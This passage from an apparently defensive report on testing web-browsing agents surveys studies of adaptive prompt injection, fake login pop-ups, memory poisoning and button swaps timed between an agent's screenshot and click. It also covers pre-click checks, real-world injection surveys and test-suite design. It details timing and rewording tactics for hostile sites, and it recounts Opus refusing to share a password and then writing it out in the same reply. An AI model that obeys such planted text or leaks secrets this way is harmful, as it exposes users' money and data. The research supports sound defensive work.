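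When only the first round counted, the attack succeeded in 3 of 315 contests against Gemini and in none against Opus or GPT-5.4. Over all 15 rounds, it succeeded in 7.9 per cent of contests against Opus, 9.5 per cent against GPT-5.4 and 16.8 per cent against Gemini. The abstract Jain and colleagues published at ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives slightly higher figures of 8.3 to 19.0 per cent. The combined success rate against the three models was 3.7 per cent by round 3, 9.0 per cent by round 10 and 11.4 per cent by round 15, and it was still rising at the end.

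Some of that could be luck, since the attacker gets 15 attempts. To check, Jain and colleagues ran three scenarios with an attacker that also had 15 attempts but could not see its earlier ones or the replies. It succeeded in 0 of 36 contests, while the attacker with that history succeeded in 13 of 36, so the gain came from learning. However, a shop owner rewording a note would have much less to learn from, because the shop's log shows only that the agent did not add the plan, whereas a written reply often explains why the model refused.

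The defending model also started each round in a fresh session with no memory of earlier attempts, so the 15 rounds resemble 15 agents visiting the shop in turn more than one agent moving through it. In the terms used earlier, this is between-run adaptation. Within a single visit, however, a browsing agent that encounters a second note may still have the first one in its input.

Successful sequences can also be reused. Jain and colleagues saved 62 of them and replayed each one unchanged, three times against each of the three models. The replays succeeded in 67 per cent of trials against the model they had originally worked against, and in 12 per cent against the others. A site owner who can tell which model is visiting could therefore get much of the benefit by replaying a saved sequence, without adapting it during the visit.

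### Presenting the request as part of the task

A note about a care plan competes with the user's request, whereas an obstacle does not, because the agent has to get past it to complete the request. The research on coding agents described earlier supports this distinction, since identical text worked far more often as an error message than in a static file.

Agents often run into login pages on honest sites. In *LoginTrap*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cloned 80 real web pages and added a pop-up to each one that presented logging in as necessary to continue, though it had a close button. An agent that clicked through to log in reached an attacker's page that asked for personal details. The agents had 1,175 ordinary tasks, such as finding information or comparing items, and their background information included invented personal details.

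Agents using Browser Use with four models (GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2) opened the login page in 93 per cent of tasks on average and typed in private details in 86 per cent. With GPT-4o in three different harnesses, between 68 and 89 per cent of tasks ended in a leak. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 went on from the login page to typing in details more consistently than GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 did. All four models are well behind the current ones.

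The attacker in LoginTrap doesn't know the user's task or the agent's reasoning. Before any visit, a model writes a pop-up tailored to each page, and two stand-in models predict whether an agent would click on it. The attacker rewrites any pop-ups that fail this check. The text stays the same during the visit, so a fixed test suite could reproduce the attack.

Agents that opened the login page without leaking anything left the form incomplete, stopped early or went back to their original task. The attack has no further step for an agent that goes back, but a shop site that adapted to the agent's behavior would have one. Its log would show that the agent had accepted the need to log in and then hesitated, so the next page could ask for less, perhaps only an email address.

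The owner can also cause the problem that a planted instruction is meant to address. In *Poison Once, Exploit Forever*, Zou, Dong and colleagues (2026) disrupted agents' browsers by dropping 40 per cent of clicks, reversing the direction of scrolling and garbling typed text. The agents' memory of an earlier task on another site included planted text telling them to open the attacker's address if they ran into difficulties. The disruption raised the share of agents that did so from 3.6 to 32.5 per cent with GPT-5-mini and from 6.4 to 23.4 per cent with GPT-5.2, but hardly changed it with two of the Qwen models.

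Zou and colleagues conclude that struggling agents are more susceptible to planted instructions. Their design can't quite show this, because the planted text applied only to agents in difficulty, so even a perfectly obedient agent had no reason to act on it without the disruption. The disrupted agents could also take up to 37 steps instead of 15, which gave them more opportunities to follow the text. The practical result still holds for an attacker who controls both the text and the disruption. A site can easily stop its own buttons from responding to clicks, and the agents seldom worked out what was wrong. GPT-5.2 clearly diagnosed a fault in its environment in 7.4 per cent of disrupted runs, and GPT-5-mini in 1.1 per cent.

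### What the agent's memory does to later attempts

What happened earlier in a visit could affect whether a browsing agent follows a planted instruction at the checkout in two ways. An agent that has followed a harmless request from the shop may come to treat the shop's instructions as part of its job, which would make it more likely to follow the next one. Alternatively, an agent that recognised the note on the product page as a trick may be suspicious of anything about care plans at the basket.

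WebTrap supports the idea of small steps only indirectly. The models it tested became more likely to continue along a path the longer it was, and the attack did much worse without its opening text. But continuing along a path is different from obeying a new instruction, and removing the opening text also broke the route.

The evidence that memory protects the agent is more direct. Jain and colleagues ran three scenarios with Opus as the attacker, once against models that started fresh each round and once against models that remembered the earlier rounds. Memory cut the attacker's successes from 31 of 54 contests to 17 of 54. In another version, the attacker's instructions were suited to a defender that remembers the conversation, and successes fell to 8 of 54. The results differ greatly by scenario:

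| Scenario | Defender starts fresh | Defender remembers | Defender remembers, attacker's instructions adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a certain account number into a list of action items | 13 of 18 | 1 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Reveal a previous user's password | 13 of 18 | 11 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Accept a paper on the strength of forged review scores | 5 of 18 | 5 of 18 | 4 of 18 |

Nearly all the protection from memory in the second column of results comes from the account number. This may be because the same number appeared in transcript after transcript, which a model with memory could notice. The password scenario gave it less to notice. In one password contest, Opus said it could not share the password, then wrote it out in the same reply while explaining how to encode passwords. Remembering a refused request doesn't help much if the model doesn't recognise that the next request is for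 the same thing.

The adjusted instructions are also slight evidence against escalating in small steps. They were meant for a continuing conversation, where an attacker could build up gradually, but they did worse than the original instructions. They may simply have produced weaker attacks, since they also did badly against fresh defenders, with 2 successes in 54.

Both views could be right for different agents. Whether memory helps the user would then depend on whether the agent accepted the earlier request or recognized it as a trick, and on what the harness keeps. A harness that keeps only actions would preserve the steps the agent took at the shop's request but discard any note that it had rejected a request, which is the worst combination for the user. None of these studies compared harnesses that keep different records.

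If a refusal does make the agent more careful, an early note can cost the owner more than it gains. Let p₁ be the chance that a note on the product page works, p₂ the chance that a message at the basket works on an agent that has seen nothing suspicious, and p₂′ the chance that it works on an agent that has already refused the note. Asking only at the basket succeeds with probability p₂. Asking in both places succeeds with probability

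p₁ + (1 − p₁) · p₂′

Suppose an early note succeeds in 5 per cent of visits (p₁) and a note shown only at the basket succeeds in 30 per cent (p₂). If refusing the early note has no effect on the agent's later behaviour, asking twice succeeds in 33.5 per cent of visits. If a refusal halves the later chance to 15 per cent, asking twice succeeds in about 19 per cent, and the owner does better to wait until the basket. The break-even value of the later chance after a refusal (p₂′) is about 26 per cent, so the early note hurts the owner if a refusal lowers that chance from 30 per cent to anything below 26.

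After the agent refuses the plan at the basket, another message can only raise the chance of selling it, so stopping makes sense only if the owner has something to lose. For example, the agent might abandon the purchase or tell the user about the shop. The owner has to guess how close the agent is to doing either from the few signs that reach the log, such as a closed message or a return to the search page. None of these studies tested an attacker that stopped.

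A direct test of the two views would show agents the same message on the same basket page after one of three histories: the agent followed a small request, ignored a note, or saw only clean pages. The tester would have to write these earlier steps into the agent's history, as Liu and colleagues did with their folder paths, so that the same agent can be tested with all three. If the tester instead sorted agents by what they chose to do, those that followed the small request might have been more compliant to begin with.

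## Pages that change between the agent's look and its click

The owner of the kettle shop can get an agent to add the care plan to its basket without persuading it to. Suppose the harness captures the product page, which has an "Add to basket" button, and the model takes eight seconds to decide to press it. Five seconds in, a script on the page replaces that button with another, "Add with care plan", in the same place. The harness then clicks the original position, and the 55-pound plan goes into the basket.

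A page can change unnoticed before the click because it keeps running while the model thinks, and the agent doesn't look again before it clicks. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) reports an average of 6.51 seconds between screenshot and action for Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23. *Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports average gaps of 4.18 to 15.43 seconds for five Android agents, depending on the agent and the task. A script can change a page in a few hundredths of a second. If the model returns several actions after one capture, the later ones rely on an even older view of the page.

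### When the same click means something else

Programmers call this kind of flaw "time of check to time of use", or TOCTOU. In the classic case, a program checks that it may open the file at a certain path and then opens it, but in between an attacker has made the path point to a different file. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, apply the idea to browsing agents. (They are a different group from the one behind AgentLAB.) Let s_c be the state of the page when the agent captures it, s_u its state when the harness carries out the action, and Bind(a, s) the element or value that action a refers to on a page in state s. The agent is vulnerable when

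s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

In words, the page has changed, and the same action now refers to something else. The second condition implies the first, but a page can also change without affecting the action, as when an advert refreshes beside the button the agent is about to click. This matters for defences because it is much easier to detect that a page has changed than to tell whether the change affects the next action.

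Jiang and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the website but uses no prompt injection, and the page must still work normally for a person. The model reasons correctly about the page it was given, and a filter that searches pages for suspicious text finds nothing because the page contains no injected instructions.

The kettle shop's server could add the plan to the order whichever button the agent pressed, but redirecting the click at least gives the owner a record of the customer choosing the plan. The attack is more useful when the click lands somewhere the attacker has no authority. In Qian and colleagues' example, a notes app brings a shopping app to the front while the agent is thinking, and the agent's tap on "new note" lands on the purchase button. Redirecting a single tap this way worked every time on all six agents they tested. The attack relies on Android letting one app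 bring another to the front, so the success rate doesn't carry over to websites.

### Three types of change and ten agents

Jiang and colleagues built a benchmark called DYNWEB from nine test pages that change after they load. Each page comes with an instruction for the agent and a verifier that checks the outcome. There are three types of change.

- **Interface changes** affect what is on the page or where it is. In one case, a news site shows an "Enter" button, and a subscription pop-up later covers it. The agent has to enter the site and summarise the article, and it fails if it ends up on the subscription page.
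- **Data changes** leave the layout alone and alter a value. The agent has to buy a plane ticket only if it costs 600 dollars or less. The price is 500 dollars when the agent looks and 700 by the time it clicks. The next page doesn't show the new price, so the agent gets no second chance to notice.
- **Expiring states** make a correct action invalid. A one-time login code runs out before the agent submits it, and if the agent always thinks for longer than a code lasts, it can request new ones for ever. The attacker gains no purchase from this, only a task that never finishes.

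The researchers added five cases on real websites: rotating promotions on eBay and Amazon, live prices on Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap, and a Google Sheets document that several people edit at once. They ran ten open-source agents on all 14 cases. Every agent failed at least two of the three types, and only interface changes separated them:

| Agents | How they click | Interface cases failed | Data cases failed | Expiring cases failed |
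|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E, WebVoyager, Browser Use | On a page element | 0 of 5 | 7 of 7 | 2 of 2 |
| The other seven | At screen coordinates | 5 of 5 | 7 of 7 | 2 of 2 |

An agent that clicks at coordinates hits whatever is at that point on the screen when the click lands. An agent that acts on elements identifies the button in the page's code. If the button moves, the click follows it, and if it disappears, the action usually fails instead of hitting something else. How the agent reads the page matters less than how it clicks. Midscene reads the page's structure but clicks at coordinates, and it failed all five interface cases.

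Identifying the element doesn't help in the plane ticket case, because the agent clicks the right button and only the price has changed. It also wouldn't stop a site owner from leaving the button in place and changing what it does. DYNWEB doesn't include a case like that because it imitates the changes that ordinary sites make.

The results show that these failures can happen but don't measure how often they do. Some of the real cases are nearly impossible to pass. An agent asked for the current price of Apple shares fails if the quote has moved by the time it answers, and a person reading the price aloud would often fail too. Jiang and colleagues kept the tasks simple so that they could attribute failures to timing, but they report no runs on static versions of the same pages.

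Chen and Wang (2026) made a comparison of this kind in *One Step, Four Clocks*, using five tasks of their own. Their Replay condition shows the agent the same changing screens as a live run but keeps a correct response valid until the agent acts. In the Live condition, the response can go out of date before then. One agent succeeded in 96 per cent of Replay runs and 29 per cent of Live runs, so most of its Live failures came from the time it took, not from confusion over the changing screens.

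Updating the click's target can also solve this problem, without a faster model. In another of their tasks, the agent had to click a moving balloon. At the higher speeds, re-aiming the click at the balloon's latest position raised success from 0 to 100 per cent with the same model and thinking time.

### Checking the page just before the click

Jiang and colleagues propose a similar second look, which they call pre-execution validation. It doesn't correct the action, but cancels it if the page has changed:

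1. When the harness captures the page, it starts two observers that are built into the browser. One records elements that appear or disappear, text that changes, and changes to attributes that affect what an element does, such as its link or whether it is disabled. The other records visible elements that change size.
2. Both observers keep recording while the model plans.
3. Immediately before acting, the harness reads the records.
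4. If there are none, it carries out the action. If there are any, it drops the action and tells the user that the page has changed.

The researchers added this check to OpenAI's sample computer-use agent, which had failed all 14 cases, and ran each case ten times. The agent no longer failed any of them. Warning the agent in its standing instructions to be careful about page updates made no difference. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each turn, compared with the 5 to 15 seconds the model typically takes to think.

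A run counts as a success for the defence even if the agent stops without finishing the user's task, and Jiang and colleagues give no figures for completed tasks. The observers also record only changes to the page itself, so they miss a price that the shop raises only on its server. Because the second observer reports size but not position, an animation that slides one button over another might go undetected by both.

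Xu's defence instead takes a new screenshot just before a click and compares it with the old one, both around the click and across the rest of the screen. It also looks for new windows. It stopped all 180 attacks that used a visible pop-up or a swapped window. But when a transparent layer over a checkout page sent the agent's order to the attacker, the defence caught only 1 attempt in 45, and that one by accident. Xu's attacker could run programs on the user's computer, which a site owner can't, but any site can put a transparent layer over its own page. Observers that watch the page's code are better able to notice such a layer.

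### Pages that change for honest reasons

Both defences react to changes unrelated to the pending action, such as the refreshed adverts and updated counters on many legitimate pages. Jiang and colleagues accept that their check will sometimes interrupt the agent needlessly, but they don't measure how often.

In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Xu's check on 49 web tasks, such as live dashboards and games, in which the page changes by itself and there is no attacker. When the check failed, the agent could decide again instead of stopping. With the check, the success rate fell from 39.5 to 33.3 per cent for a large model and from 34.7 to 32.0 per cent for a small one. Most of the loss came on dashboards and brief notifications, where comparing pixels can't distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that spoils the click.

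The size of the loss is uncertain, though. In separate runs, Su and colleagues rebuilt the ordinary loop, with no check, in their own software. It scored 33.3 per cent with the large model, the same as the loop with the check.

Su and colleagues' own system, NightWatch, is more selective. A small model monitors the screen and runs a fixed set of checks, such as whether the button the agent is about to press is still there and uncovered. The harness discards the click only if the checks suggest that it is out of date. NightWatch can also interrupt the large model's reasoning when something important appears. Success rose to 44.2 per cent with the large model and stayed at 34.7 per cent with the small one. They did not test NightWatch against a hostile page, which might be able to mislead the monitoring model.

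The harness in *RunAgent SuperBrowser* (2026) makes a narrower check before clicking. It finds the intended element and confirms that the element is on top at the click point. This tests whether Bind in the formula has changed, not whether the page has, so an advert refreshing elsewhere doesn't affect it. The check would catch the pop-up over the "Enter" button but not the 700-dollar ticket.

To catch the change in the ticket's price, the harness would have to identify the price as something the agent's decision depended on. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could let an agent submit an action with a precondition, which could include the price, and refuse the action if the precondition no longer holds. They also suggest letting an agent briefly freeze part of a page while it acts. Browsers currently offer neither feature.

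### A site that times the change to the agent

DYNWEB changes its pages on a fixed schedule, whatever the agent does. An agent can therefore pass an interface or data case by clicking before the page changes or by looking at it after the change, so its result depends partly on whether its speed suits the schedule.

By Qian and colleagues' averages, the last of the five agents looked at the screen 3.84 seconds after the attacker's app opened, and the first tapped after 4.60 seconds. To catch all five, a change made at one fixed time would have to fall in the 0.76 seconds between. An attacker who knows which agent is visiting has a window of at least four seconds. Each agent's delay was fairly stable from task to task, so the attacker could measure it in advance.

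The kettle shop's owner could also measure the delay during the visit. A script on the shop's pages can log the pauses between actions to the millisecond, as Lugoloobi and colleagues did. The script can't detect when the agent looks at the page, but if the agent waits about nine seconds before each action on the first two pages, the owner can swap the buttons on the product page after five seconds and expect the swap to fall between the look and the click.

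This should work well against an agent with no defence. An agent that checks the page before clicking is a much harder target, because the change has to land between the check and the click. Jiang and colleagues measured this remaining gap at about 0.13 seconds. They work out the attacker's chances by supposing that the planning time is equally likely to fall anywhere between a and b seconds. If the remaining gap lasts w seconds, and w is shorter than b − a, the best possible chance of hitting it is

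w / (b − a)

With planning times of 10 to 15 seconds, the attacker's calculated chance of success is 0.13/5, or 2.6 per cent. The attacker did worse in practice. Changing the page at 13 seconds succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials, and changing it at a random moment between 10 and 15 seconds succeeded in 3 of 1,000.

A site that measures the agent's delay could narrow the range. Jiang and colleagues argue at one point that an attacker can't observe the planning time, but in their stress test they assume, more realistically, that an attacker can estimate it by probing. In Xu's data, the gap between look and click had a standard deviation of 3.59 seconds across ten different tasks, but only 0.52 seconds when the agent repeatedly faced similar checkout tasks. Under the same assumption of equal likelihood, a standard deviation of 0.52 seconds corresponds to a range about 1.8 seconds wide, which would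 raise the best possible chance to roughly 7 per cent. The owner can't just keep trying, because a change that comes too early stops the agent and alerts the user.

Random waits, which Lugoloobi and colleagues tested as a defence against fingerprinting, would have mixed effects here. If the agent doesn't check the page again before clicking, a wait between the look and the click gives the site more time to change it. If the agent does check, a random wait before the check makes it harder for the site to time a change between the check and the click.

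A site may be able to time a change by detecting the pointer, without predicting when the agent will click. Some harnesses move the pointer to the button before pressing it, and a script can respond when the pointer arrives. If the harness has already made its last check by then, the change could take effect before the click. Jiang and colleagues' stress test used only timed changes, so its success rates of 0.2 and 0.3 per cent don't apply to a site that reacts to the pointer.

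## Deciding whether a test needs websites that respond

A responsive site costs more to build and run than a fixed suite, so a tester should first ask whether the agent will face attackers who can respond to it. Staging, rewording and well-timed changes all require an attacker who can watch the agent during a visit and change what it receives next, and many attackers can't do either.

### Who can respond during a visit

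A site's owner can respond to an agent during a visit, unlike a user who can only post there. Liu and colleagues make the same distinction in WAInjectBench, and they also count someone who has taken over a site as an owner, because that person has the same control. An attacker who breaks into a legitimate shop's site, for example, can read its logs and change its pages, and also reaches its regular customers.

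Companies that supply scripts to a site and operators of remote tool servers can also respond, without owning the site. Many shops load scripts from outside companies for visitor statistics or a chat window. A script placed directly in the page can record clicks, rewrite the text around it and fetch new text from its company's server, so whoever controls that company can respond on every shop that uses the script. An advert confined to its own frame can change only itself. A remote tool server is a service that the agent calls over the network. Its operator receives every call and writes every reply, as in Fu and colleagues' attacks on coding agents. The operator may learn more than a site owner does, because the model writes the calls and may put much of the user's request into them.

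Someone who reviews the kettle on a large marketplace has none of this. They can edit the review later, which is between-run adaptation with almost no feedback. Their attacks can still work very well. One published attack that Liu and colleagues list used only forum posts and issue reports and succeeded in up to 97.6 per cent of cases. But a fixed suite can reproduce such an attack faithfully, because the real post also stays the same whatever the agent does.

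The exception is a review that links to a page the reviewer owns, because if the agent follows the link, that site can respond. A tester who wants to rule out responsive attackers has to check that the agent stays on the marketplace.

### What researchers have found on real sites

No published survey of real websites describes a site that chose its planted text based on what an agent did during a visit. Several surveys describe text addressed to AI systems, and a few describe sites with some of the parts needed to respond this way.

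The largest count is by Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from October 2025 in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They checked the 27,860 matches by hand, reviewing similar ones in groups, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages. Those pages were on 285 of the 24.8 million hosts, or about one in 87,000.

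Site operators planted 80.6 per cent of these injections. People who supplied content to a platform, such as job adverts, planted 17.6 per cent, and commenters planted 1.8 per cent. So most of the injections came from people with enough control to make the site respond, but Khodayari and colleagues describe most of the text as static strings. When they added results from two smaller sources, 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of the 15,387 injections. About 8,900 were meant to disrupt the model, mostly by making it produce nonsense, and about 4,100 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing content. Few were meant to rob a user, and 13 were meant to extract secrets.

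Around 3,100 tried to find out whether the visitor was an AI. Most of these asked any AI to include a certain word in its answer, for example in a sign-up form, and 598 told it to contact an outside address or otherwise reveal itself. An agent that obeys tells the owner it is an AI, which a responsive site needs to know before it can serve AIs something different. A crawl can't show what the owner does with that information.

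In 2026, Google also searched Common Crawl. It matched known phrases, had its Gemini model judge whether each match was out of place on its page, and had people review the results. Google published no counts, but its malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Most authors seemed to be individuals running experiments or playing pranks. The example most specific to agents sent AI readers to a page that streams endless text to waste their resources. Google's description does not suggest that the page monitored its visitors.

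Security companies report fewer sites but more malicious ones. *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team, describes 12 cases from the company's own monitoring. They include hidden commands to delete a database, make a donation and buy running shoes. A scam advert for military glasses contained 24 injection attempts, hidden or encoded in different ways, aimed at AI systems that review adverts. A script on that page decoded some of the text only after a delay, so that a scanner that read the page early would miss it. The delay didn't depend on anything the visitor did. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled an ad checker in actual use.

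In July 2026, Zscaler, another security company, described two campaigns in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. The first used fake documentation for a Python library, with hidden text instructing coding agents to buy a three-dollar licence key to fix an error. Zscaler built an agent that could make payments, set no spending limit, and ran it on the site with each of 26 models, four of which paid. The second imitated DeBank, a cryptocurrency portfolio tracker, with hidden text identifying the copy as the official site. Two of the 26 models judged it legitimate, each in a different set-up, but none did when Zscaler also gave them the real site.

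Both campaigns served the hidden text to every visitor, and the first site also tried to sell the key to human developers. According to SC Media, comments in the fake DeBank page name Bing Chat and Copilot as targets, but the page could name them without detecting whether a visitor was one of them. The first site's script did respond to a payment by producing a fake key. It would presumably have done so for anyone who paid, so a fixed suite could reproduce this.

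The two companies' findings can't simply be added together, because the running-shoe site is on both lists. Both companies also sell protection against such attacks.

### Sites that openly treat agents differently

Legitimate businesses also serve agents different pages. In August 2026, Lane requested articles from the magazine *Time* under the names of different browsers and crawlers (*How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, 2026). Requests sent as Chrome got the ordinary page, while requests sent as one of the programs that OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity use to fetch pages got a stripped-down text version from the same address. About a quarter of these text versions contained an advert written for AI systems. The adverts were labelled as sponsored and took up between 41 and 70 per cent of the pages they appeared on.

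Each advert carried a new identifier every time *Time* served it, and its links passed the identifier on, so the advertising company can connect one agent's page view to a later click. A responsive site would keep records like these and use them to change what it serves, but Lane did not report an advert that changed because of something the agent had done. *Time* seems to recognise these programs by the names they declare and by their connections, so an agent using the user's own Chrome would probably get the page served to people.

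In Lane's first attempt, requests sent with curl, a command-line tool, wrongly suggested that *Time* refused several AI programs outright. Requests sent under the same names from a Python program got the text version with adverts, probably because curl's opening TLS message didn't match the name it was using. Lane recommends repeating any such check with a second, unrelated tool, because the result from a single tool may depend more on the tool than on the site.

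### What a crawl cannot count

*Time* gave Common Crawl's crawler an empty refusal, so a survey of that archive would have missed the adverts. Other sites treat the crawler as an AI bot. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, examined the headers of 217 million responses from Common Crawl's September 2026 collection. Headers are lines of technical information that a server sends with a page. Only 30 sites had an injection attempt in their headers, and 22 of those were pranks. But 139 sites sent a header recording whether they had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified the crawler as one.

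A site that serves planted text to every self-declared AI program might well serve it to Common Crawl too. The survey has a bigger gap for sites that target browsing agents, because the crawler fetches pages without typing, scrolling or putting a kettle in a basket. If a shop's owner waits for such behaviour before adding the planted text, the crawler gets the clean page and the survey counts the shop as harmless.

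One result from Khodayari and colleagues suggests that this is hard to detect. In January 2026, they reopened pages in an automated Chrome browser to check whether people could see the planted text, and in 1,583 of 4,608 cases it was gone. They attribute this to expired listings and edited pages, which is surely right for many of them. But a site that hides its text from automated browsers would have produced the same result. Fetching each page with the crawler and the browser at the same moment would separate the two explanations.

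Most of the injections that Chen and colleagues collected came from pages that a deployed browsing agent had read, so they may include text served only to agents. But each entry is a single page. If the kettle shop put one note on the product page and a reworded one in the basket, the collection would at best contain two unconnected entries. Finding a responsive site requires an ordered record of every page an agent received during a visit, and a second visit in which the agent behaves differently. The companies that run browsing agents are in the best position to collect this data.

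The weight of a survey that finds no responsive sites depends on how likely it was to find one. Let d be the chance that it would have found at least one if such sites existed. Finding none then multiplies the odds that they exist by

1 − d

Someone who starts at even odds and puts d at 5 per cent ends up at about 49 per cent, so the survey barely changes their estimate. With d at 90 per cent, they end up at about 9 per cent. For crawls that never click anything, d must be close to zero. It is higher for the security companies, whose analysts open sites and read their code, but an attacker policy can run entirely on the server, where the analysts can't read it.

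### Whether to test for it now

One reason to wait is that the real-world injections in these surveys are mostly crude and seldom work on better models. When Khodayari and colleagues had models summarise 100 of the affected pages in four forms, the closed-source models followed the planted text in 5 of 800 runs.

Attackers who want to do better also have easier options than responding to the agent. The page with the military glasses contained 24 variations at once, which gave the attacker some of the benefit of rewording without having to watch the agent. A fixed test suite can reproduce all of this, and anyone can rerun it. If an agent often fails the fixed suite, that needs fixing before anyone pays for a harder test.

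The case for testing now is that websites can respond to agents using ordinary web programming. Online shops already track sessions and build pages from them. *Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026) describes a personal website that, in April 2026, served one of three hidden prompts, chosen at random, telling AI agents to contact a logging address and give their names. Over 11 days, the site's log recorded 59 requests, 11 of them the owner's tests. Choosing the next prompt from that log instead of at random would take a few more lines of code. Google expects attacks to become more numerous and more sophisticated, partly because attackers now use AI agents to automate their work.

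The two sides mainly disagree about whether attackers gain enough from responding to the agent to justify the effort, and surveys can't settle that. The laboratory results of Fu and colleagues and of Jain and colleagues suggest that they might, although an attacker running a website would see much less than Jain and colleagues' attackers did. An agent released today will also still be in use when attackers have had time to try responding.

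Waiting therefore makes sense for an agent that reads one page and writes a summary, since the site has little chance to respond to it. It makes much less sense for an agent that visits several pages of a stranger's site and can make payments, because a single successful attack is expensive for the user.

Whether a test needs websites that respond also depends on which sites the agent may visit. Khodayari and colleagues found lower injection rates on the 10,000 most popular domains and the highest concentration among domains ranked between 100,000th and one millionth. Shopping and job sites had raised rates even near the top of the ranking. On large platforms, the attacker is also likely to be someone who can post content but can't control how the site responds.

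In the table, outside scripts on a site count as owners, and the tester always runs a fixed suite first. An agent that fits several rows needs the tests from all of them.

| What the agent may do | Which sites it visits | Who can write to them | Which test follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and summarise while signed out | Any | Anyone | Fixed suite |
| Act in the user's accounts | A short list run by the user's employer, with no outside scripts | Staff | Small fixed suite, in case an attacker takes over a staff account |
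| Act in the user's accounts | Large platforms, without following links out | Other users, through posts | Fixed suite with planted posts, revised between runs |
| Act in the user's accounts | Large platforms and the sites they link to | Other users, and owners of the linked sites | The same suite, plus a responsive site behind a link |
| Buy things, sign in or enter personal details | Unfamiliar sites found by searching | Their owners, and anyone who has taken one over | Responsive site |
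| Call remote tools | Any | Operators of the tool servers | Tool server that responds to the agent's calls |

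## What tests with fixed pages measure, and what they miss

A fixed suite, the first test for any agent, measures the share of planted texts the agent follows among those it encounters on prewritten pages. How well that share predicts an agent's behavior in the kettle shop depends on what the fixed pages leave out. For some purposes, fixed pages are also better than any test that replaces them.

### What a fixed suite does well

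Tests with fixed pages give every agent the same pages, so one agent can't do worse because the site served it a stronger attack. BrowseSafe++, the collection of attacked pages by Chen and colleagues, also has a clean copy of each page that differs only in the planted text. In 32,187 of its 38,675 pairs, that text comes word for word from a real page that a browsing agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. If an agent completes the user's task on the clean page and does something else on the attacked one, the planted text is the likely reason.

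Tests that use only pages containing attacks can make a weak agent look more secure than it is. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) reports that the small model Gemma3-4B resisted attacks better than Qwen3-4B but completed fewer ordinary tasks. Some of its resistance may have come from being unable to carry out instructions, including the attacker's.

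Testing two versions of an agent on identical pages makes it easy to catch a regression, where the new version does worse than the old one. Suppose a company reruns 1,000 attacked pages after an update and the result changes on 16 of them. On 14 of these, only the old version resisted the attack, and on the other 2, only the new one did. If the update had made no difference, each changed page would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, and a split this uneven would occur about 0.4 per cent of the time. On a responsive site, the two versions might visit different pages, leaving the tester without such pairs to compare.

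A fixed suite also takes few runs. Chen and colleagues replayed 1,024 planted texts once each, for 1,024 runs per agent. They then let an attacker revise each text for up to 64 attempts. Claude Sonnet 5 withstood all 64 attempts on about 710 of the tasks, so those tasks alone took more than 45,000 runs.

The result of a test with fixed pages also doesn't depend on how good the attacker is. The result of an adaptive test does. Hofer and colleagues had a model write planted texts meant to work across many office tasks, and tried them on an agent driven by GPT-5. The attack succeeded in 4.7 per cent of runs when GPT-5 also wrote the texts, and in 0.4 per cent when the smaller GPT-5-mini wrote them for the same agent. The success rate in an adaptive test therefore depends on both the agent and the attacker, so a tester who switches to a better attacker next year can't compare the two years' results.

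A high failure rate on fixed pages is enough to show that an agent is unsafe, even without testing it against a cleverer attacker. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* tested agents driven by a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on pages with fixed pop-ups that posed as, for example, sign-in requests or security checks. With no defence, the attack succeeded in 89.3 per cent of runs when the agent had a list of page elements and in 92.0 per cent when it had only screenshots.

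Fixed suites go out of date, though perhaps slowly. Chen and colleagues sorted 30,552 distinct real injections by type of attack, place on the page and goal. Of the 614 combinations they had found by late September 2026, 481 had appeared by the end of 2025. The proportions changed more. Texts that assign the agent a new role rose from 21.4 to 34.8 per cent of distinct injections between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. The categories are broad, so a new argument of an old type doesn't count as a new combination.

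### What fixed pages leave out

In the main test on BrowseSafe++, the agent's standing instructions state that it has just read a page, and the attacked page follows, so the test starts at the attack. In the kettle shop, the owner serves the attacked page only after an agent has searched, filtered and filled a basket, and an agent that behaved differently would never receive it. The collection has few examples from that late in a visit. Only 183 of the 38,675 pairs are checkout pages, and 72 have planted text that spans pages.

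To prepare the later pages in advance, the writer of a suite would need a version of each page for every possible history of the agent's reactions. If the agent can buy the plan, ignore the message or close it on each page, there are 3 possible histories after one page and 81 after four, so the fifth page would need 81 versions. The suite would also need software to give each agent the version that matches its history. That software would turn the fixed suite into a responsive site with its attacker policy stored as a table.

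With less work, a tester could let one agent walk through a responsive site, save every page it received, and serve the saved pages to other agents. The replay works until an agent does something the first one didn't. If the first agent refused the plan and the second accepted it, the second gets a basket page containing a message that criticizes it for refusing. This can happen even when the same agent is tested twice, because it may take a different route on its second run.

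A test that starts the agent on the attacked page also leaves out the agent's history. The agent has no earlier note from the shop in its input and no record that it did the shop a small favour. These could change what it does at the checkout in opposite directions. This gap is narrower than the first, because a fixed suite can spread its planted texts over several pages, as WebTrap did.

Tests with fixed pages also miss the effects of timing. A saved page can't swap a button after the agent reads the page but before it clicks, and even DYNWEB's pages change on a fixed schedule.

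### Ten tries at 2 per cent each

Suppose an agent follows 2 per cent of the texts in a fixed suite. A tester might report that the kettle shop has a 2 per cent chance of selling the care plan. But the shop can ask more than once. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

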